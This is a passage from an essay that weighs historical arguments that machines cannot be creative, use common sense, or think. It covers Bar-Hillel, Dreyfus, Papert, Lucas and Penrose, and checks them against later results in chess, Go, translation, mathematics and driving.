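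Experts have been more critical. Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had professional writers apply tests of creativity to short stories from the *New Yorker* and from 2023 models. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests. In 2025 Chakrabarty and other colleagues ran a blind comparison of human and machine passages in the styles of fifty prize-winning authors. Readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and examples. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, such readers preferred the model's passages. Imitating an existing style in a short passage is easier than writing a good novel or inventing a style.

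Doubts about machine art have fared similarly. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, an essay on the danger of underestimating AI, says that ten years ago people doubted whether machines could make art, and that studies now find a preference for machine art. The essay does not name any of the doubters. The study it cites, by van Hees and colleagues, showed people pairs of artworks, one by a person and one by the image generator DALL·E 2. One group preferred the machine's pictures, and a second group could identify them more often than by chance.

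Machines can therefore write verse and make pictures that ordinary readers and viewers like as much as human work, and sometimes more, so the claim that they could not was wrong. The evidence about expert judges is more mixed and changes quickly with the model and its training.

### New mathematics

Mathematics is a better place to test originality, because a proof is right or wrong regardless of who likes it. A result still has to be correct, new and the machine's own work, and each needs a separate check.

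In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, another program scores the results, and the best versions are developed further. One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using his method twice, by treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of blocks, takes 49. Anyone can confirm AlphaEvolve's method by multiplying out the formulas, and other researchers later found a version that does not need complex numbers. Critics pointed to a method from 1970 that takes only 46 multiplications, but it depends on being able to swap the order of the factors, so it does not work on blocks and cannot speed up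 the multiplication of larger matrices in the same way.

Other announcements have turned out to be wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding solutions that mathematicians had already published. The executive deleted his post.

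A stronger case followed in January 2026 with Erdős problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 produced an argument, and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, turned it into a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. Nobody had found the same result in earlier work, though people found similar results with similar proofs. Erdős's original wording was also ambiguous, so mathematicians first had to decide what he meant.

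Even with a Lean proof, therefore, people must still check that the formal statement matches the original problem and that nobody had already proved it.

AlphaEvolve's matrix method refutes the claim that machines can never do anything new. Nobody knew the method, so nobody could have ordered the machine to carry it out. But people at DeepMind chose the problem and wrote the program that scored the attempts, so Peirce's claim that machines cannot find their own problems has held up better than Lovelace's. A language model will suggest research questions if asked, but nobody has clearly shown that a machine can pick a question because it finds it worth asking, and it is not obvious what evidence would show that.

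### What remains of Descartes's second test

Descartes expected a machine that was good at some things to fail at others because each action needed its own arrangement of parts. A language model does not fit this expectation, since the same network with the same weights can translate a letter, write a program and discuss a sonnet. It still fails at tasks that most people find easy. These failures are weak evidence that it has no understanding, though Descartes would have taken them as proof. People also do some things well and others badly, and a machine with an odd mix of strengths may simply have learned in an unusual way.

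Descartes imagined machines with bodies like ours, so his test also covered everything that people do with their bodies. Turing left this out on purpose, using typed messages so that a machine would not lose for lack of a human body. He remarked that his child machine, having no legs, could not be asked to go out and fill the coal scuttle.

In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it still made mistakes. A person staying in an unfamiliar house can usually find the cups, make tea, calm the dog and turn off the water when a pipe bursts. Nobody has shown a robot that can reliably do all of this, so Descartes's second test remains unmet for physical work, but his reason for expecting machines to fail it no longer holds.

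## The claim that skill and common sense cannot be programmed

Descartes thought that a machine would need too many parts to cope with every situation that people can. From about 1960, critics of symbolic AI argued that it would need too many rules, and that nobody could write most of them down. Everyone knows that wet floors are slippery and that a cup goes on a table the right way up, but people rarely say so. They also have skills, such as riding a bicycle, that they cannot fully explain.

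### The box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel became one of the first full-time researchers in machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1951. By the end of the decade he had turned against the field's main goal, fully automatic translation of high quality. Bar-Hillel (1959), in *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States*, called it unreasonable. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, supported this with a very short story about a boy called John who looks for his toy box, finds it and is very happy. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen."

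"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers told that a toy box is in a pen choose the second meaning at once, because they know that a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make this choice.

Bar-Hillel was answering the American mathematician Warren Weaver, who had suggested in 1949 that a computer could work out a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know about the things described. A program that relies on neighbouring words might correctly take "pen" to mean the writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it would wrongly do the same in "The inkstand was in the pen".

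Some of Bar-Hillel's colleagues proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge. He dismissed this as "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People work out such facts when they need them rather than storing them. He accepted that a machine might draw the same inferences, but said that nobody had a serious proposal for making it draw them when a person would.

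He also warned that early progress could mislead. A program might cut the number of possible versions of a Russian sentence from tens of thousands to 81, leaving only four ambiguous words with three possible translations each. Resolving those last few words may still take many times the effort of all the others.

In 1960 Bar-Hillel ruled out high-quality, fully automatic translation only for the foreseeable future, and he recommended that machines and human editors work together. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, siding with a minority who were quite certain that fully automatic translation "will never approach" the work of qualified translators, even for scientific texts. Oettinger (1963), who had programmed a Russian–English dictionary at Harvard, broadly agreed with his criticism. In 1966 an American government report found no prospect of useful machine translation, and most of the funding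 stopped.

### Dreyfus on what experts see

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. According to Brey (2001), RAND released his very critical report over their objections. The report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared AI researchers to alchemists who had extracted mercury from ore and then spent centuries trying to make gold by the same methods.

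Newell and Simon's programs solved problems by searching through possible steps, using rules of thumb to decide which to try. They thought people did much the same, and recorded people thinking aloud to discover their rules. Dreyfus pointed to a chess player in one of these recordings who begins by noticing that a rook is undefended. The player had not checked every piece in turn, since Newell and Simon estimated that people consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move. Dreyfus argued that the player first "zeroes in" on an interesting part of the board and only then "counts out" moves. He thought that cues from the whole board, at the edge of the player's attention, make that part look promising or dangerous.

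Dreyfus asked why a player who had unconsciously counted out thousands of moves before noticing the rook would then switch to a slow and clumsy conscious version of the same process.

Outside games, he thought the difficulty was much worse. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that checked everything that might matter would never finish, and one that ignored most of it would sometimes miss the decisive fact. Rules for deciding what is relevant would not help, because the machine would need further rules to decide when those applied.

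Dreyfus divided intelligent activities into four areas:

| Area | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Word-by-word translation, simple memory games | Good |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translation of ordinary language, recognising distorted patterns | None |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts, simple logic | Good |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, difficult mathematical proofs | Slight |

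In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how people become experts. They wrote that a learner driver changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without thinking of a rule. They also had the chess master Julio Kaplan add numbers spoken at about one a second while he played at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence that a master can play well without deliberate calculation, but it does not show what his brain was doing unconsciously.

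### Four assumptions and a tree

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, attributed the optimism of AI researchers to four assumptions:

- **Biological:** the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as its on-off switches.
- **Psychological:** the mind works by applying rules to separate pieces of information.
- **Epistemological:** people may not follow rules, but researchers can still describe what they do in rules that a computer could use to do the same.
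- **Ontological:** the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense apart from the others.

The epistemological assumption matters most for building a machine. Astronomers use equations to predict where planets will go, even though planets do not solve equations. A programmer might likewise find rules that reproduce a skill, even if skilled people never use them. Dreyfus replied that the laws of physics describe a body as moving matter and do not specify which features of a situation are important to a person. He thought people know what is important largely because they have bodies and needs.

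Dreyfus's impossibility claim was about digital computers, which he took to need explicit rules and facts. He accepted that an artificial agent could be intelligent if its parts were sufficiently like those of a human being, and he did not believe in a soul or a vital force.

The analogy with climbing a tree comes from Dreyfus's 1965 report. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the first well-known collection of AI papers, had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus wrote that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. The climber does get closer to the moon, but has to come down and build something else to reach it. The analogy explains how early successes can mislead, but it does not show that they did so in AI. To argue that they did, Dreyfus relied on his arguments about relevance and on the number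 of possible moves in games like chess.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

People often say that Dreyfus declared chess impossible for computers and then lost to one. In 1965 he made several claims about chess, of different strengths:

- "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." This was a statement about 1965. He also reported that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell and Simon's program in 1960. He was mocking Simon's prediction that a computer would be world champion by 1967.
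- A program that uses rules of thumb to discard moves will sometimes discard the winning one, so people will always be able to win some games against it. He called this only a practical objection, because a computer could in principle work through every possibility.
- Trying to define a term such as "danger" exactly would lead in a circle. Whether a piece is in danger can depend on whether a checkmate is possible elsewhere, which can depend on which pieces are in danger.
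- Significant developments in chess would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer.

He forecast that digital computers would not get much better at chess, and wrote that "the boundary is near". He did not say that no machine could ever play chess, or that a computer would never beat a ten-year-old.

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. The mathematician Seymour Papert, who arranged the game, describes it in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves beside Dreyfus's words "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. He was right about the quoted sentence, but his defeat still counted against his forecast that little improvement was possible.

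Five years later Dreyfus called himself "a rank amateur" and rated Mac Hack a weak amateur at best. He added that the program seemed to have stopped improving, as one would expect from the limits of digital computers. The optimists had exaggerated too. Dreyfus quoted the British researcher Donald Michie, who wrote in 1968 that machines could already play chess at championship level.

### Papert's reply

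Papert accused Dreyfus of the "superhuman human fallacy", which means demanding that a machine do what no person can. Dreyfus had complained that a machine betting on horses would sometimes overlook the decisive fact. Human bettors also overlook such facts, which is why bookmakers stay in business.

Papert also objected that Dreyfus ignored questions of quantity. Dreyfus had put draughts and chess in different areas, partly because he believed that a draughts program could explore all possibilities up to twenty moves ahead. Papert took the average number of legal moves to be about 7 in draughts and 30 in chess. Twenty moves of draughts therefore give 7²⁰, or about 80 quadrillion, possible sequences. A computer that examined a million of them every second would need about 2,500 years. Draughts programs could not search everything either, so the difference from chess was one of degree. Papert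 wrote that if a problem was too big for the small computers of the 1960s, one should ask what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do.

Papert answered the point about noticing the rook by arguing that introspection reveals little about how the brain works. A person looking at a clear blue sky, for example, sees no trace of the separate light-sensitive cells in the eye. This reply weakens Dreyfus's argument against unconscious calculation but does not show that such calculation takes place.

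Papert was less convincing on common sense. He thought a machine would need a great deal of knowledge, and that the main obstacles were shortages of money and skilled people. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project to see whether a machine could be given that knowledge. Over the following decades his staff entered millions of everyday facts and rules by hand. Cyc had some commercial uses but never acquired general common sense, which supports Bar-Hillel's and Dreyfus's doubts that all of it could be written down.

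### "Cannot" and "ought not"

Mortimer Taube, an American pioneer of computer indexing, argued in *Computers and Common Sense* (1961) that machines handle only formal symbols, while human language and thought are not wholly formal. A year earlier he had written of machines, "They cannot play chess any more than they can play football." He meant that playing a game includes enjoying it and seeing the spaces between the pieces, and he accepted that a machine could calculate whether a line on the board was empty. Deep Blue therefore did not refute him, but his claim is still hard to accept because blind people play chess without seeing those spaces.

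Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, made a moral argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The AI researcher John McCarthy had asked him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He held that even if a computer could reach the same verdicts as a judge, it ought not to judge people or act as their psychotherapist, because those roles call for respect and understanding between human beings. He also claimed that machines cannot learn some of what people know, because people learn it only by being treated as human beings by others. Better machines could count against this claim, but they cannot refute the moral argument. They may make it more urgent, because a rule against using computers in these roles is needed only if computers can fill them.

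### Chess and Go

In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong by beating the world champion in 1997.

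Deep Blue also refuted Dreyfus's forecast. He had written that every rule for limiting the search either discarded good moves or left too many to examine. But alpha–beta search, which some programs already used in 1965, skips only moves that cannot affect the final choice. Suppose a program has found one move that keeps the game level. If it then finds that the opponent can answer a second move by winning a rook, it can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other answers.

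With 30 legal moves in each position, looking twelve moves ahead means examining 30¹², or about 5 × 10¹⁷, positions. At Deep Blue's 200 million a second, this would have taken 84 years. If a program considers the best moves first, alpha–beta search reduces the number to about

2 × 30⁶ ≈ 1.5 billion,

which would have taken about seven seconds. Real programs do not know the best moves in advance, so they save less, but they still save enough to make deep searches practical. Dreyfus was right that the number of possibilities grows exponentially and wrong about how soon this would stop progress.

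He was more accurate in suggesting that a person who chose the interesting area and left the counting to a machine would be "a formidable opponent". In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. The best programs have since improved so much that human help rarely adds anything.

Go has far more legal moves than chess, around 250 in a typical position, and it is hard to tell who is ahead. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

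AlphaGo learned from millions of positions in human games and then from playing against itself. One neural network proposed a few promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search explored the positions that could follow. Dreyfus had written in his 1965 table that Go and chess needed "global intuition and detailed counting out". That is a fair description of how AlphaGo chose its moves, even though it ran on digital computers.

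Programs of this kind still have odd weaknesses. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding one of its groups of stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board. Another program had found the tactic, but Pelrine used it without a computer's help. A human player would probably have noticed the danger.

### Translation and Winograd schemas

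Machine translation improved after researchers stopped trying to write all the rules. Around 1990 a team at IBM used the English and French records of the Canadian parliament to estimate which words and phrases correspond. Google switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016. Bar-Hillel had not expected statistical methods to help. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) includes a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics".

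Language models can now tell that John's toy box was in a playpen, which refutes Bar-Hillel's claim that no imaginable program could. He was right that nobody would write the universal encyclopedia by hand, but like Robert French thirty years later, he did not consider how much a machine might learn from text. Weaver's advice to look at the surrounding words works quite well for a machine that has learned from billions of other sentences.

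Bar-Hillel's more cautious claim, about the foreseeable future, held for decades. His 1962 claim that machines would never approach qualified translators has proved wrong for widely used languages. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system matched human translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then showed professional translators whole articles instead of single sentences, and the translators preferred the human versions. The organisers of machine translation's main annual contest reported in 2024 that language models had taken over, but that translation was still not solved. Human editors are still needed, because a mistake in a contract or a medicine leaflet can be serious enough that somebody has to check every line.

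Winograd schemas test the kind of knowledge that Bar-Hillel's example requires. The computer scientist Terry Winograd published the first in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about councils and protests to tell who is meant.

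In 2011 the Canadian researcher Hector Levesque proposed a set of such puzzles as an alternative to the Turing test. He wanted puzzles that a computer could not solve by looking up which words often occur together. He had long been interested in how people answer questions they have never seen before, such as whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase (Chauvet, 2018, *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*).

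At a contest in 2016 the best program got 58% right, where guessing would have scored a little under half. By 2019 a language model had reached about 90% on a standard set of 273 puzzles, close to the human score. But that year Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues made 44,000 new puzzles and removed many that could be solved by word association, and the best model scored 79%, against 94% for people. Later models have narrowed that gap too. Either the expectation that these puzzles would defeat programs without common sense was wrong, or the models have some common sense. Which is true is part of a current dispute about how the models reason.

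### Driving and housework

In 1972 Dreyfus remarked that nobody expected the AI of the time to produce a robot that could cross a busy street. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a left turn across oncoming traffic. In a desert race for driverless vehicles that year, the best one covered less than eight miles of a 142-mile course.

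By early 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was providing several hundred thousand paid rides a week in American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars turn left across traffic, but they rely heavily on learning from data, so Levy and Murnane may still be right that nobody could write all the rules. In 2025 Waymo's researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The company has an interest in the result, and its cars do not drive everywhere or in all weather.

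Unusual situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. Waymo had to correct its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Later that month, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but some stopped and blocked traffic while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Driverless cars have refuted the claim that no machine can drive in a city, but not the broader claim that none can drive wherever and whenever a competent person can.

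Household robots are further behind. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid called NEO. Buyers could choose to have an employee steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it that autumn, a person controlled everything she saw it do, and NEO took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. Physical Intelligence's robot tidies without a person steering it, but tidying is only part of housework.

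Machines have done better at bodily skills with a narrow goal. Dreyfus suggested in 1967 that a robot's calculations would be too slow for table tennis. Papert replied that this was a routine engineering problem, and that MIT's robot could already catch a ball. In 2024 a Google DeepMind table tennis robot beat every beginner it played and about half of the intermediate players, but lost to all the advanced ones. Papert was right that speed was not a fundamental obstacle, but the problem took much longer to solve than a routine one would.

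### Whether events proved Dreyfus right

Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic AI. Programs written in the 1970s and 1980s could give useful advice on a narrow subject, such as blood infections, but failed on questions slightly outside it. They lacked the background knowledge he had described, and adding more rules did not supply it. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh grade his predictions in *AI prediction case study 2* and also credit him with real insight. In 2007 Dreyfus said he figured he had won and AI researchers had given up.

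Five years later a neural network made far fewer mistakes than its rivals in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Dreyfus had said that no digital computer could recognise varied and distorted patterns or translate between languages.

Dreyfus's defenders can reply that he ruled out only computers that follow rules about the world. In 1965 he quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who thought translation and pattern recognition might need a computer whose single components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". A neural network is much like that, since its individual numbers seldom have a meaning that anyone can state. On this view, learned systems succeeded because they were not built on the assumptions Dreyfus had criticised.

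The reply is fair to Dreyfus's criticism but does not make his conclusion right. He said in 1965 that the flexible machines Shannon wanted could not be digital computers, but neural networks run on digital computers. By 1972 he had accepted that a digital computer can in principle simulate any process that a precise mathematical function describes. The rules the computer follows need not be about horses or playpens, since a neural network's rules are only arithmetic. He objected that simulating the brain's physics would take far too long, but a useful network turned out to need much less detail.

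Hubert Dreyfus took neural networks seriously when they became popular again in the 1980s. As Chauvet explains, he and Stuart Dreyfus defended them in 1988 against researchers who thought that intelligence must consist of manipulating symbols. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) accepted that a network could learn without anyone giving it rules or a theory of the subject. He now had doubts about how it would generalise, because any set of examples fits many patterns and a network might learn one that people would find absurd. He suspected that a network would share our sense of what is relevant only if it also had something like our bodies, needs and emotions.

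This doubt has some support. Researchers found in 2013 that tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, could make a neural network misidentify it completely. But language models usually group things and answer questions in ways that people find sensible, even though they have no human body or needs. They learned from human writing, and people mostly write about what matters to them, so a machine can pick up much of our sense of relevance from text. It is less clear that reading can teach a machine physical skills, such as carrying a full cup of tea upstairs.

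### The AI effect

After Deep Blue's victory, many people concluded that chess had never needed much intelligence, which is the standard example of the AI effect. Papert had described this habit in 1968. He pointed out that however well a machine plays chess, someone can say it is not intelligent because people programmed it. If it learns, they can say it learned only under special conditions and not by talking to people in English. He had some sympathy with the complaint, since a program that does one thing well and nothing else is not very intelligent.

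Such a redefinition can result from a discovery. Hofstadter had predicted that a champion chess program would need general intelligence. In 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, he admitted his mistake and said that chess could evidently be played without deep thought, as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. This does not show that Kasparov played without thinking, because he could not search at Deep Blue's speed and had to choose his moves in another way.

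Lowering one's opinion of a task only because a machine has done it is an evasion. To avoid this, a critic should be able to say what the machine lacks and name another task that would reveal it. Sakaguchi and colleagues did this for the Winograd schemas. They suspected that models were exploiting associations between words, so they removed many of those clues, and the scores fell. If the scores had stayed the same, their suspicion would have been wrong.

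The same check works for driving. Anyone who now says that driving never needed common sense should expect driverless cars to manage without it when traffic lights fail. When the lights failed in San Francisco, some driverless cars had to request help from a person.

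## Attempts to prove mathematically that machines cannot think

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus based their arguments on what nobody knew how to program, and systems that learn from data later overturned several of their conclusions. Others have argued from mathematical proofs, which no new method can overturn. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose started from a theorem about the limits of formal proof. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues started from a theorem about how long some searches take, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith started from the mathematics of averages. Hardly anyone disputes the theorems, but critics do dispute the premises that each argument adds to reach a conclusion about minds.

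### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are exact enough for a machine to check every step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In the 1920s many mathematicians hoped to find a consistent formal system that could settle every question about whole numbers. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements about whole numbers.

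He began by turning formulas into numbers. Suppose that the sign 0 has the code 6 and the equals sign has the code 5. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 6, 5 and 6, which become powers of the first three prime numbers:

2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶ = 243,000,000.

Each whole number is a product of primes in only one way, so anyone can work back from 243,000,000 to the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a number too. The claim that a certain list proves a certain formula then becomes a claim about two numbers, so the system can handle it like any other arithmetical claim.

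Gödel used this coding to write a sentence, G, that amounts to "F contains no proof of G," where F is the system in which G is written. G refers to itself without containing a copy of itself, using much the same trick as the Python program that prints its own text.

- Suppose that F proves G. Then a proof of G exists, and F can confirm this by arithmetic. But G means that no such proof exists, so F has contradicted itself.
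- Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G.
- G means exactly that, so if F is consistent, G is true.

This reasoning can be formalized in F, so F can prove "If F is consistent, then G." If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which it cannot do. This is Gödel's second theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Lucas and Penrose

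In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), Lucas wrote that Gödel's theorem seemed to him "to prove that Mechanism is false". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that produces mathematical truths follows fixed rules, so some formal system describes everything it can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
3. A person who understands Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true.
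4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot.
5. The same goes for every machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the human mind.

An engineer could add the Gödel sentence that the machine cannot prove as a new axiom, but the improved machine would then have a new Gödel sentence that it could not prove. Lucas saw the dispute as a contest in which the mechanist has to name a particular machine and Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence.

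Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later book uses computations that never stop. A computer that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will search for ever, and a mathematician can prove this without waiting. Penrose asked whether all such proofs could come from a single procedure:

1. Put all computations that act on a whole number into a numbered list.
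2. Suppose that a procedure A contains every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops. A receives two numbers, *q* and *n*. If A halts, then computation *q*, acting on *n*, never stops.
3. Give A the same number twice. It now depends on only one number, so it is itself on the list, at some place *k*.
4. Give A the number *k* twice. A is now examining computation *k* acting on *k*, which is the very computation that A is carrying out.
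5. If this computation stopped, A would have shown that it never stops. So if A makes no mistakes, the computation never stops, and A never shows that it doesn't.
6. But the previous step has just shown it. Mathematicians therefore do not rely on a procedure that they can know to be free of mistakes.

Penrose concluded that the brain does something no computer can simulate. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) points out that he allows that thinking may be computation in some sense, though not in a Turing machine's sense. Anything no computer can simulate would require physics beyond quantum mechanics, because, as Fox argued, an ordinary computer can simulate quantum mechanics. Penrose looked for this new physics in a future theory of gravity, and with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff he proposed that it affects microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve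 cells. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the necessary quantum states would collapse far too quickly to play any part in thought. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute Tegmark's figures.

The argument still has supporters. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) cites both men in its case against the view that the mind is a computer.

### What a person needs to know

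Lucas's third step is the weak one. Gödel's proof shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional statement too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960.

| Statement | Can a consistent F prove it? | Can a person prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| If F is consistent, then G. | Yes | Yes |
| F is consistent. | No | Only with knowledge from outside F |
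| G | No | Only with the same knowledge |

People do know that simple systems are consistent. Nearly all mathematicians accept that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved it by methods that go beyond those axioms. But a computer using a stronger system can check Gentzen's proof too.

A system that captured everything a mathematician can prove might take billions of symbols to write down, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it was consistent. Experts have wrongly believed that much shorter systems were consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system to provide a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902, when the second volume of his book on it was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction. In 1935 Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser found a contradiction in a system by their teacher, Alonzo Church.

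People have limitations similar to the one Lucas found in machines. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Other people can see that it is true, but that does not make them more intelligent than Lucas.

Turing had answered the argument before Lucas made it. He said in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, but that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that "makes no pretence at infallibility". Gödel's theorem shows that a consistent system cannot prove G, but a computer can still print G or give good but inconclusive reasons to believe it. In his 1950 paper Turing added that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits, and that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has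 not outdone all machines at once, since another machine can answer the question that defeated the first.

Lucas admitted that people contradict themselves, but argued that they do so by mistake and take it back when they notice, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including 0 = 1. This is true of formal systems, but a computer program can also make guesses, discover that two of them conflict and withdraw one. A formal system that lists only proven theorems does not describe such a program.

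Penrose gave a similar answer about mistakes, saying he was concerned with what mathematicians can establish beyond doubt once they have corrected their errors. He also offered an argument that does not require anyone to inspect the program. Suppose a mathematician trusts her own reasoning and assumes she is the system F. She infers that F is sound, meaning it proves only truths, and that it remains sound when the statement "I am F" is added. She then concludes that the Gödel sentence of this larger system is true. The larger system should prove everything she can conclude on that assumption, but it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose argued that she therefore cannot be F.

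The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from the reasoner's certainty that her own reasoning is sound. Anyone with that certainty can derive a contradiction without assuming anything about machines, so the argument gives no reason to reject the assumption that she is F.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind can solve. He believed the first, but he did not claim that his incompleteness theorem proved it. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that a person might be a machine and be unable to find out which one, a possibility the theorem does not rule out.

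### Dr Ingenia's task

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation, which Lucas and Penrose denied. If it is, a program that behaves like a person exists. They argue that nobody can find it by learning from examples of human behaviour, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time.

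They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, and make her task easier than any real engineer's:

- She has perfect data about what people do in different situations, with no errors or bias.
- She can use any method of machine learning, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that would do the job exists and fits into her computer's memory.
- Her method does not have to work every time, and the program it finds only has to do slightly better than chance.

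In the formal version, a situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. The program chooses from a fixed set *B* of behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains the ones that a person might show in situation *s*. The program succeeds if

probability of choosing from *B*ₛ ≥ |*B*ₛ| ÷ |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction is the success rate of choosing at random. If people might show two of eight possible behaviours, it is 25%. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*. If situations are 100 digits long and *d* = 2, the program would need to be right 25.01% of the time.

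Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A computer doing a billion steps a second would take 40 trillion years to finish the second method.

Their proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples of questions with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program answers all such questions correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, assuming, as most experts do, that certain famous problems have no fast solution. The proof then goes as follows:

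1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method.
2. Give it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Run the method several times and test the programs it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program does better than chance, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.
5. This would be a fast solution to a problem that has none, so Dr Ingenia has no fast learning method.

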